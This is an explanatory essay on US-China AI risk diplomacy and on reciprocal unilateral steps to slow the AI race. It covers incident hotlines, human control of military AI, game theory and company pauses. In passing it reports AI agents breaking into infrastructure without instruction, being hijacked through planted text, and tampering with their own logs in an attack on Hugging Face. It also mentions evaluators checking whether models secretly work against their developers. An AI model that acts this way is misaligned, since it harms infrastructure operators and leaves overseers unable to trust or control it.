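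A message that arrives may still mean something different to the recipient than to the sender. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Biden and Xi reopened talks between their armed forces and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Lawfare. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Mint that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

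In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing with Washington would put Beijing somewhat at odds with Moscow. The sentence does not cover early warning, targeting advice or anything else that shapes a leader's decision.

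At trade talks in New York in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng what the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments described the outcome differently. They did so again after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

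| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should prevent its misuse; AI must stay under human control |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the wording the United States uses |
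| Shenzhen, November | Humans take part in any military decision AI makes; no autonomy for major military actions | The two should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The incident channel, the most concrete item, appears in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The sentences Lonergan quotes from the Chinese statement do not mention it, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Chinese media confirmed it. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House did not specify a start date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. Trump told reporters afterwards that China wanted to stop American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

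The promised exchange may have taken place at the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump and Xi discussed AI. The Korea Times thought the White House meant that meeting, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that, about a week before the summit, Bessent said Washington had established the dialogue and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

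The Shenzhen talks produced an oral understanding. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes him alongside Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported a more general remark by Xi about human control. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

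Bessent's wording also covers two different rules, one about "any" military decision and one about "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule because it makes a military decision, but it would satisfy the second if, as is probably the case, its strike is not a major action. "Involved" could mean anything from planning the operation to clicking a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

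### Lonergan's assessment and the missing information

Lonergan cautiously supports the September measures. She is somewhat optimistic because Washington and Moscow agreed similar ones during the Cold War, and she thinks a narrow crisis channel is usually better than none. Her reservations are that either side can easily abandon a voluntary measure, that talks can become an end in themselves, and that characteristics peculiar to AI limit how far the Cold War precedent applies.

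Lonergan mentions an incident that shows why a channel might be worth having. While American forces were fighting Iran, she writes, an AI system produced an intelligence report that was wrong and that almost led to war with China. Al Bayan, summarising an analysis in The National Interest, describes a report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for nuclear weapons, and says American forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials learned of the error. Lonergan dates her case to the spring and Al Bayan gives 26 September, so these may be separate incidents or one that has been misdated. In either case, a working line would have let Washington ask about the ship, though it would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

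The Cold War hotlines connected governments that owned their missiles and knew where they were. When an AI safety incident occurs, it is the company that knows what happened. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law requires AI companies to report such incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. The federal office that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

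China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Each government would therefore be promising to share information it does not reliably receive.

Some worries about AI agreements are probably overstated. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so the pace of change matters less than it seems, and an agreement made now would cover capabilities that remain in flux for years rather than months. This is plausible for military equipment but applies less to the agents that companies are testing, whose abilities can change with each new model.

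Trust is a larger obstacle. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, supports incident reporting that applies equally to both countries, but expresses suspicion that Washington would use the language of arms control to lock in its lead. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). An official who believes this will struggle to trust a Chinese accident report. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where a report does not accuse either government.

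### Sisson and Jiang's proposals

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue between American and Chinese experts since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published separate proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September summit. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes both proposals.

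- Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

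Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. A rule about who may start an attack would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, since nobody started them on purpose. It could still help after an attack by making "the machine did it" a less useful excuse for a deliberate attacker. If both governments had promised that only a human could launch such an attack, a government that blamed its AI would be admitting that it had broken its promise.

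The experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A hotline is too slow for that unless somebody is already on the line, so safety depends on keeping agents out of those networks, which is why the strict proposals about nuclear command make sense. After interference with a port, hospital or power company, leaders usually have hours or days, so a call can help.

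### A sample procedure

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the scheduling system of the port of Ningbo in eastern China. The cranes stop, and nobody in Washington knows about it. The deadlines below are suggestions, because the American and Chinese governments have published none.

1. **The company calls Washington within an hour of suspecting its agent.** It stops the agent, preserves the records and rings a government office that is open day and night. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, which is too slow for this purpose.
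2. **Washington calls Beijing within two more hours.** The caller could be the State Department's risk reduction centre, whose staff have handled such messages for decades. It rings a Chinese office that the two governments have named in advance.
3. **The first message contains only facts that will hold up.** An American company's agent may have entered the port's system. The caller gives the time and the network addresses, confirms that the company has stopped the agent, adds that Washington knows of no official who ordered the act, and says when the next call will come.
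4. **Beijing acknowledges within 30 minutes.** The duty officer says only that the message has arrived and names a technical contact. Chinese leaders would have to approve this reply in advance, so that the officer does not have to wait for them during the incident.
5. **Engineers talk within 12 hours.** The Americans supply the agent's commands, and the Chinese compare them with the port's own logs and report whether the intrusion has ended.
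6. **Washington sends a written account within three days.** It covers what the company told the agent to do, whether an outsider hijacked it, which other systems it reached and what remains unknown.
7. **Ministers speak if someone has died, the port serves the navy or the engineers disagree.** Otherwise the two offices review the case together within a month, as the navies did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

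The procedure also has to work in the other direction, since in 2026 victims sometimes noticed an intrusion before the developer did. Beijing would send the network addresses to Washington, which would pass them to every large AI company and demand a reply within a day. Until the companies reply, American officials should say that they know of no order for the intrusion and do not yet know whether a company's agent was responsible. A flat denial would be a serious mistake, because the company might find the intrusion only weeks later, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

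The governments would also have to agree on what triggers a call. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance counts an agent as instructed if an outsider has hijacked it with planted text. That distinction helps a company find the fault, but either kind of agent could stop the cranes at a port such as Ningbo. The effect should therefore trigger the call, for example any intrusion into infrastructure in the other country, and the written account can cover the cause.

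The two offices should report small incidents to each other by text message. There were so many break-ins in 2026 that a minister who took a call about each one would soon have stopped listening. Regular routine messages also help the offices get to know each other and make an unusual message easier to notice.

### What would make Beijing believe the call

A government that attacked the port on purpose could also call and say it was an accident. The call is persuasive only to the extent that an innocent government would be more likely to make it than a guilty one. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three possible actions by Washington should change Beijing's estimate of the probability that the disruption was an attack. In the last column, Beijing starts out nearly certain that it was, perhaps because the two countries are already in a crisis over Taiwan.

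| What Washington does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | Estimate, starting from 50% | Estimate, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nobody ordered it | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Reports the intrusion before Beijing notices it | 50% | 5% | 9% | 47% |
| Hands over records that match the port's logs | 80% | 10% | 11% | 53% |

Assurances alone do not change the estimated probability of an attack. An early report is strong evidence against one, because an attacker would rarely reveal an intrusion that its victim had not noticed. That is a good reason to set short reporting deadlines for companies. In a crisis, neither an early report nor matching records would be enough alone, but together they would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent if they were independent. They might not be, since an attacker who had prepared false records could also plan an early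 report.

Matching commands in the records would show which agent broke in, but not who told it to. A company could file a digital fingerprint of each agent's instructions with a neutral body every day to show later that nobody had rewritten them, though this could not rule out a secret order given some other way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their own logs, so the company should keep its records where the agent cannot reach them.

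Other reasons for disbelief have little to do with the evidence. Beijing would be more suspicious if the company also worked for the Pentagon, if the port supplied the Chinese navy, or if Washington had wrongly denied an earlier incident. If a Chinese agent blacked out an American city by accident and Beijing made a similar call, the American official who received it would remember Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington says works for the Chinese state and has hidden inside American power, water and transport networks since at least 2021. Beijing would have to explain why this intrusion was different.

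## Slowing the race by reciprocated unilateral steps

A government or company that wants to slow the race can slow down a little by itself, without waiting for an agreement, then say so publicly and see whether its rival follows. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed this idea into a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted to break a deadlock in which each superpower refused to make the first concession. AI companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did are in a similar deadlock.

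### Osgood's rules

Osgood saw the arms race as a series of threats, each provoking a matching one, and wanted to run it in reverse. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes several of his rules. The main ones, with two that he set out elsewhere, are:

- Announce each step before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
- Invite the rival to respond in some form, but do not make the step depend on the response.
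- Carry out the step on schedule, and continue with others for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.
- Choose steps that the rival can check.
- Keep the ability to retaliate, and use it if the rival exploits a concession.
- Take larger steps only if the rival matches the smaller ones.

He also wanted the steps to vary, from science and trade to weapons, and did not want the rival to know the next one in advance. Announcing each step before taking it makes it harder for a suspicious rival to dismiss it as an accident or a sign of weakness. Carrying it out regardless of the rival's response shows that it is not a bargaining trick.

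Choosing the size of each step is difficult. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking it, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. In some situations, no step meets both conditions.

### What happened in the laboratory

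Psychologists tested GRIT with games in which two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or compete for points. Often the experimenter scripts one player's moves and varies them to see how the real player responds. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules. Players cooperated more when the other side announced its intentions and then did what it had said. Repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and keeping roughly equal power protected the conciliatory player from exploitation.

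The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, players first penalised an opponent who retaliated equally, more mildly, more harshly or not at all. The opponent then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Players who had met equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had met a different level of retaliation, but the difference faded, which the experimenters suspected was because the opponent kept cooperating even when players exploited it. An opponent who had never retaliated did not do significantly worse, so the experiment only weakly supports the rule about keeping a threat in reserve.

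These players risked only points, in a session that lasted perhaps an hour. They had no generals, voters or allies to satisfy, and they could see at once what the other side had done. The experiments are good evidence that announcing a step and then carrying it out makes a stranger more cooperative, but weaker evidence about how governments would respond.

### Kennedy's halt and the Soviet reply

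On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*, he also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Khrushchev later called the speech the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt.

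| Period | American steps | Soviet steps |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Halted atmospheric tests; stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN | Announced a halt to building strategic bombers; stopped opposing UN observers in Yemen |
| June to August 1963 | Agreed to the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Agreed to both |
| Following months | Announced cuts in military spending, fissile material production and troops in Central Europe | Announced similar cuts |

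Russia Matters, a Harvard project, notes that the two sides announced the later cuts separately and did not negotiate them in detail.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) treats the exchange as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's. The Soviets reciprocated each American gesture, and tension fell, although most gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily. The experiment had slowed by the autumn. Etzioni thought the administration worried that hopes were running too high, with West Germany objecting and an election approaching. Moscow had also begun to make offers, and Washington had to respond to them or spoil the improved mood. A government that begins GRIT may therefore lose control of how fast the concessions grow.

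It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew the book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Even if Bundy was right, the episode shows how Moscow responded to a unilateral step, though not that a planned sequence would have gone further.

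Historians can also explain the Soviet response without GRIT. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. American University's *Norman Cousins* describes how Cousins, a magazine editor, had been carrying messages between them, so each already had some idea of what the other would accept. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had reason to want calm in the West. Both countries gave up little by halting, because they had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962 and Soviet missiles were already replacing bombers. All of these probably helped, and the speech gave both governments an occasion to do something they already found attractive.

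### Halts that failed

The first attempt at the earlier moratorium on nuclear testing failed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States was about to begin its own series and went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped, without a treaty. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would start again, and it exploded a bomb two days later. According to the Hoover Institution, the new series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, of more than 50 megatons.

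Soviet engineers must have spent months of the moratorium preparing to test again. Each side could detect a large test but could not easily see preparations for one. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but took almost eight months to return to atmospheric tests, so it had kept only part of its ability to respond in kind. A company that has paused training can likewise use the pause to buy chips, collect data and design the next run.

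Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing followed most of Osgood's rules and still failed. He announced it in July 1985, began it on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, invited the United States to join and extended it several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and doubted that it could verify a ban. Reagan made a different offer at almost the same time, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, so each government was offering a step that the other did not particularly want.

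The halt did have one lasting result. In 1986 Soviet scientists let American seismologists, working for a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. This made Soviet restraint easier to check and weakened the argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its territory. Gorbachev declared another testing halt in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States within a year. The Soviet offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Cold War had ended and the United States had less use for new warheads. Neither country is known to have carried out a full nuclear test explosion since the early 1990s.

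### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest unilateral nuclear steps began on 27 September 1991, when President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. Under normal circumstances, US surface ships and attack submarines would also no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons. Bush invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals, and President Yeltsin of Russia added more in January 1992. By one common estimate, the two countries took about 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

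*Just GRIT and Bear It*, an article about reviving arms control with Russia, credits GRIT with bringing the two sides together under both Kennedy and Bush. The 1991 exchange fits some of GRIT's rules, since Bush announced his steps and did not wait for a reply. But he did not begin with a small concession, and the two sides did not agree on inspections. The United States still does not know how fully Russia kept its promises, and American officials have accused Russia of breaking some of them.

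The circumstances explain much of the speed. Hard-line officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and both Washington and Moscow feared that thousands of small, portable warheads would end up scattered among the states of a collapsing Soviet Union. The American army also had little use for nuclear shells meant to stop an invasion through Germany, which was now united, so Bush could safely take a large first step by giving them up.

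Rivals in these cases matched steps they had their own reasons to take. Unilateral steps seem better at revealing a common interest than at creating one. Their advantage over a treaty is speed. The 1991 withdrawals began within days, while START I took nine years to negotiate.

### Tit-for-tat

Repeated games help to explain why governments that have begun to cooperate may have reason to continue. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of computer programs submitted by experts, in which each pair played a prisoner's dilemma 200 times. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. It never cheated first, punished cheating at once, and resumed cooperating once its opponent did.

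If two tit-for-tat players are already racing, each copies the other's last move and they race forever. GRIT adds a unilateral concession that lets them stop.

Axelrod's payoffs were 5 for cheating a cooperative opponent, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual racing, and 0 for the player who cooperates while the other cheats. Let w be the weight a player gives to each round compared with the one before, which is low if the player is impatient or thinks the game may soon end. Suppose the opponent answers any cheating by racing in every later round.

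- Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − w).
- Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperation is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6.

If a lead in AI is decisive, cheating might be worth 20. Cooperation then requires a w of at least 17/19, or about 0.9. If w measures only the chance of another round, players should expect two rounds in all when w is 0.5 and about ten when it is 0.9.

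| Value of cheating once | Weight needed if the rival then races for good | Weight needed if the rival plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.78 | No weight is enough |
| 20 | 0.89 | No weight is enough |

The values in the last column are higher because a player facing tit-for-tat can cheat, accept one round of punishment and cheat again. When the prize is large, one round is not enough to discourage this, so the rival has to threaten longer and harsher punishment.

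Even the figure of 0.9 holds only if the cheater can still be punished. If a decisive lead let the winner keep receiving 3 or more in every round, cooperation would fail however much the players valued future rounds. The one-shot race models are closer to that case. Reciprocity is therefore most useful well before anyone is near a decisive lead, when cheating would gain a lead of weeks rather than permanent control.

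Forecasts matter for the same reason, because Axelrod's condition depends on what the players expect. A chief executive who tells investors that superintelligence is a year away also tells rivals that few rounds are left. If everyone knew which round was the last, each player would cheat in it. Knowing that, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

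### When a move is misread

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating, and one mistakenly thinks the other has cheated. It retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave them both racing, and each then gets 1 a round. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the players eventually spend about a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, and the average falls to 2.25.

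Later researchers found that it helps to forgive some apparent cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs and players who care a great deal about the future, the best rate is about one time in three, and a quarrel that starts with a single mistake then ends after three rounds on average. But when the payoff for cheating is 20, punishment has to last, which leaves little room for forgiveness. Mistakes also do the most damage when the reward for cheating is highest, so players have to rely more on checking and less on forgiveness than they would at lower stakes.

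AI companies can easily misread a rival's pause. If a company releases a product that it finished before the pause began, rivals may conclude that the pause was a pretence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models in late November 2026. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of the work was done after OpenAI's September pause.

### What the companies did in 2026

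Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February. The earlier version had promised to stop training more capable models if the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The new version dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The change has some logic, because rivals can easily exploit a promise that holds whatever they do. But a company that will slow down only if all its rivals do is back in the deadlock that Osgood wanted to break. Rivals also learned that Anthropic could withdraw a promise that had become burdensome.

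In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposed three steps:

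1. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic would do this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The first step follows Osgood's rules closely. Amodei announced it beforehand, it did not depend on a reply, and it was meant to make other promises checkable. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk also welcomed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be easy to see but would do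 little to reduce the danger of a company automating its research privately.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month to work on safety and security, and said the pause had a "real competitive cost". The pause was a response to OpenAI's own problems, not an offer to rivals.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice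 of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-like access Altman promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he makes a similar complaint about the industry's pledges in general, and blames the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than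 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 per cent of the time before the next model arrived, and a 90-day wait would cover 75 per cent. The company could keep using its previous model in the meantime, so these figures don't show how much research would slow, but the legal requirement would be a much larger step than the voluntary one.

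OpenAI replied within hours with its own proposal. Companies would agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To measure the steps, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive, and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards.

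### Scoring the steps

| Step | Announced beforehand? | Can outsiders check it? | Who matched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February | Published as policy | Yes, the text is public | Not a concession |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | Yes | Partly, through what evaluators publish | OpenAI, in words the same day and in part by November |
| Trump declines to slow the race, September | Yes | Yes | Not a concession |
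| OpenAI pauses training, September | Not as an offer to rivals | Hardly | No company explicitly |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity figures, November | Yes, with a call for others to follow | Only if others can repeat the test | No company so far as is known |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Only after deciding on it | Hardly | OpenAI proposed limits but no delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Disclosed in November | An embedded evaluator could check | No company so far as is known |

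The steps involving evaluators are the easiest to check, while the pauses are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Because a false statement there could bring legal penalties, even the post's author believes that something in the schedule moved. This is a weak check, but a government could build on it by requiring companies to report the dates of large training runs under penalty of law.

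The motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A leader that persuades its rivals to stop keeps its lead, which was the Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan. Delaying its own model, by contrast, uses up some of that lead. Both sides of the argument can cite ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay could slow such a company and still leave it moving faster than in 2025.

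How much of its lead a company gives up by delaying depends on the rival. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. Anthropic's step was therefore large for a company acting alone, but would have been fairly small for the United States if all the leading American companies had taken it together. The nearest rivals have to match a step first, because they can gain most from ignoring it.

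Antitrust law limits what American competitors can agree to, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Independent public steps are easier to defend than a joint promise to slow production, though publicly inviting competitors to follow would still raise legal concerns.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government did not take up the companies' calls to slow down. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump played down the idea that his administration should step in. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." In Axelrod's terms, he was describing a game with a decisive prize, where cooperation is hardest to sustain. The nearest precedent is Reagan's refusal to match Soviet restraint in the 1980s, since he too saw more value in continuing.

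China's response was no warmer. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for all parties to develop AI together and said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. A Global Times editorial had called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In the essay, Amodei had called for a slowdown, but also for the United States to stay ahead of China by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips to it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

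Osgood would have allowed the United States to keep its chip controls, just as he allowed it to keep its missiles. But his rules require each step to look like an attempt to reduce tension, and Beijing had little reason to see the proposal that way, since it promised China nothing. The essay also came from a company, so a Chinese official could not tell whether Washington would keep a promise Amodei made, or whether a concession to Anthropic would win anything from the US government.

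Since October the two governments have talked about human control of military AI, but neither has publicly offered to slow its companies in return for restraint by the other. Amodei thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. The steps so far therefore partly test GRIT among American companies, but they don't test it between the two countries.

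A government could begin with a small step. Washington, for example, could announce that for six months every leading American company would wait 30 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Evaluators from a country both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, would inspect the records. Washington would invite Beijing to make any comparable gesture, such as publishing the dates and sizes of its companies' largest training runs, and would keep to the schedule whether or not Beijing replied. If China responded, Washington could extend the wait to 60 days and offer something in a different field, such as licences for older chips. If China did nothing, the companies would have lost 30 days per model, and Washington could try a different small step before giving up. If a Chinese company used the time to rush ahead, Washington would end the wait and explain why.

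Thirty days is short compared with a lead of six months or more, so the risk is tolerable while the lead is that large. The risk would be much harder to accept if the two countries were level, or if either were close to fully automated research.
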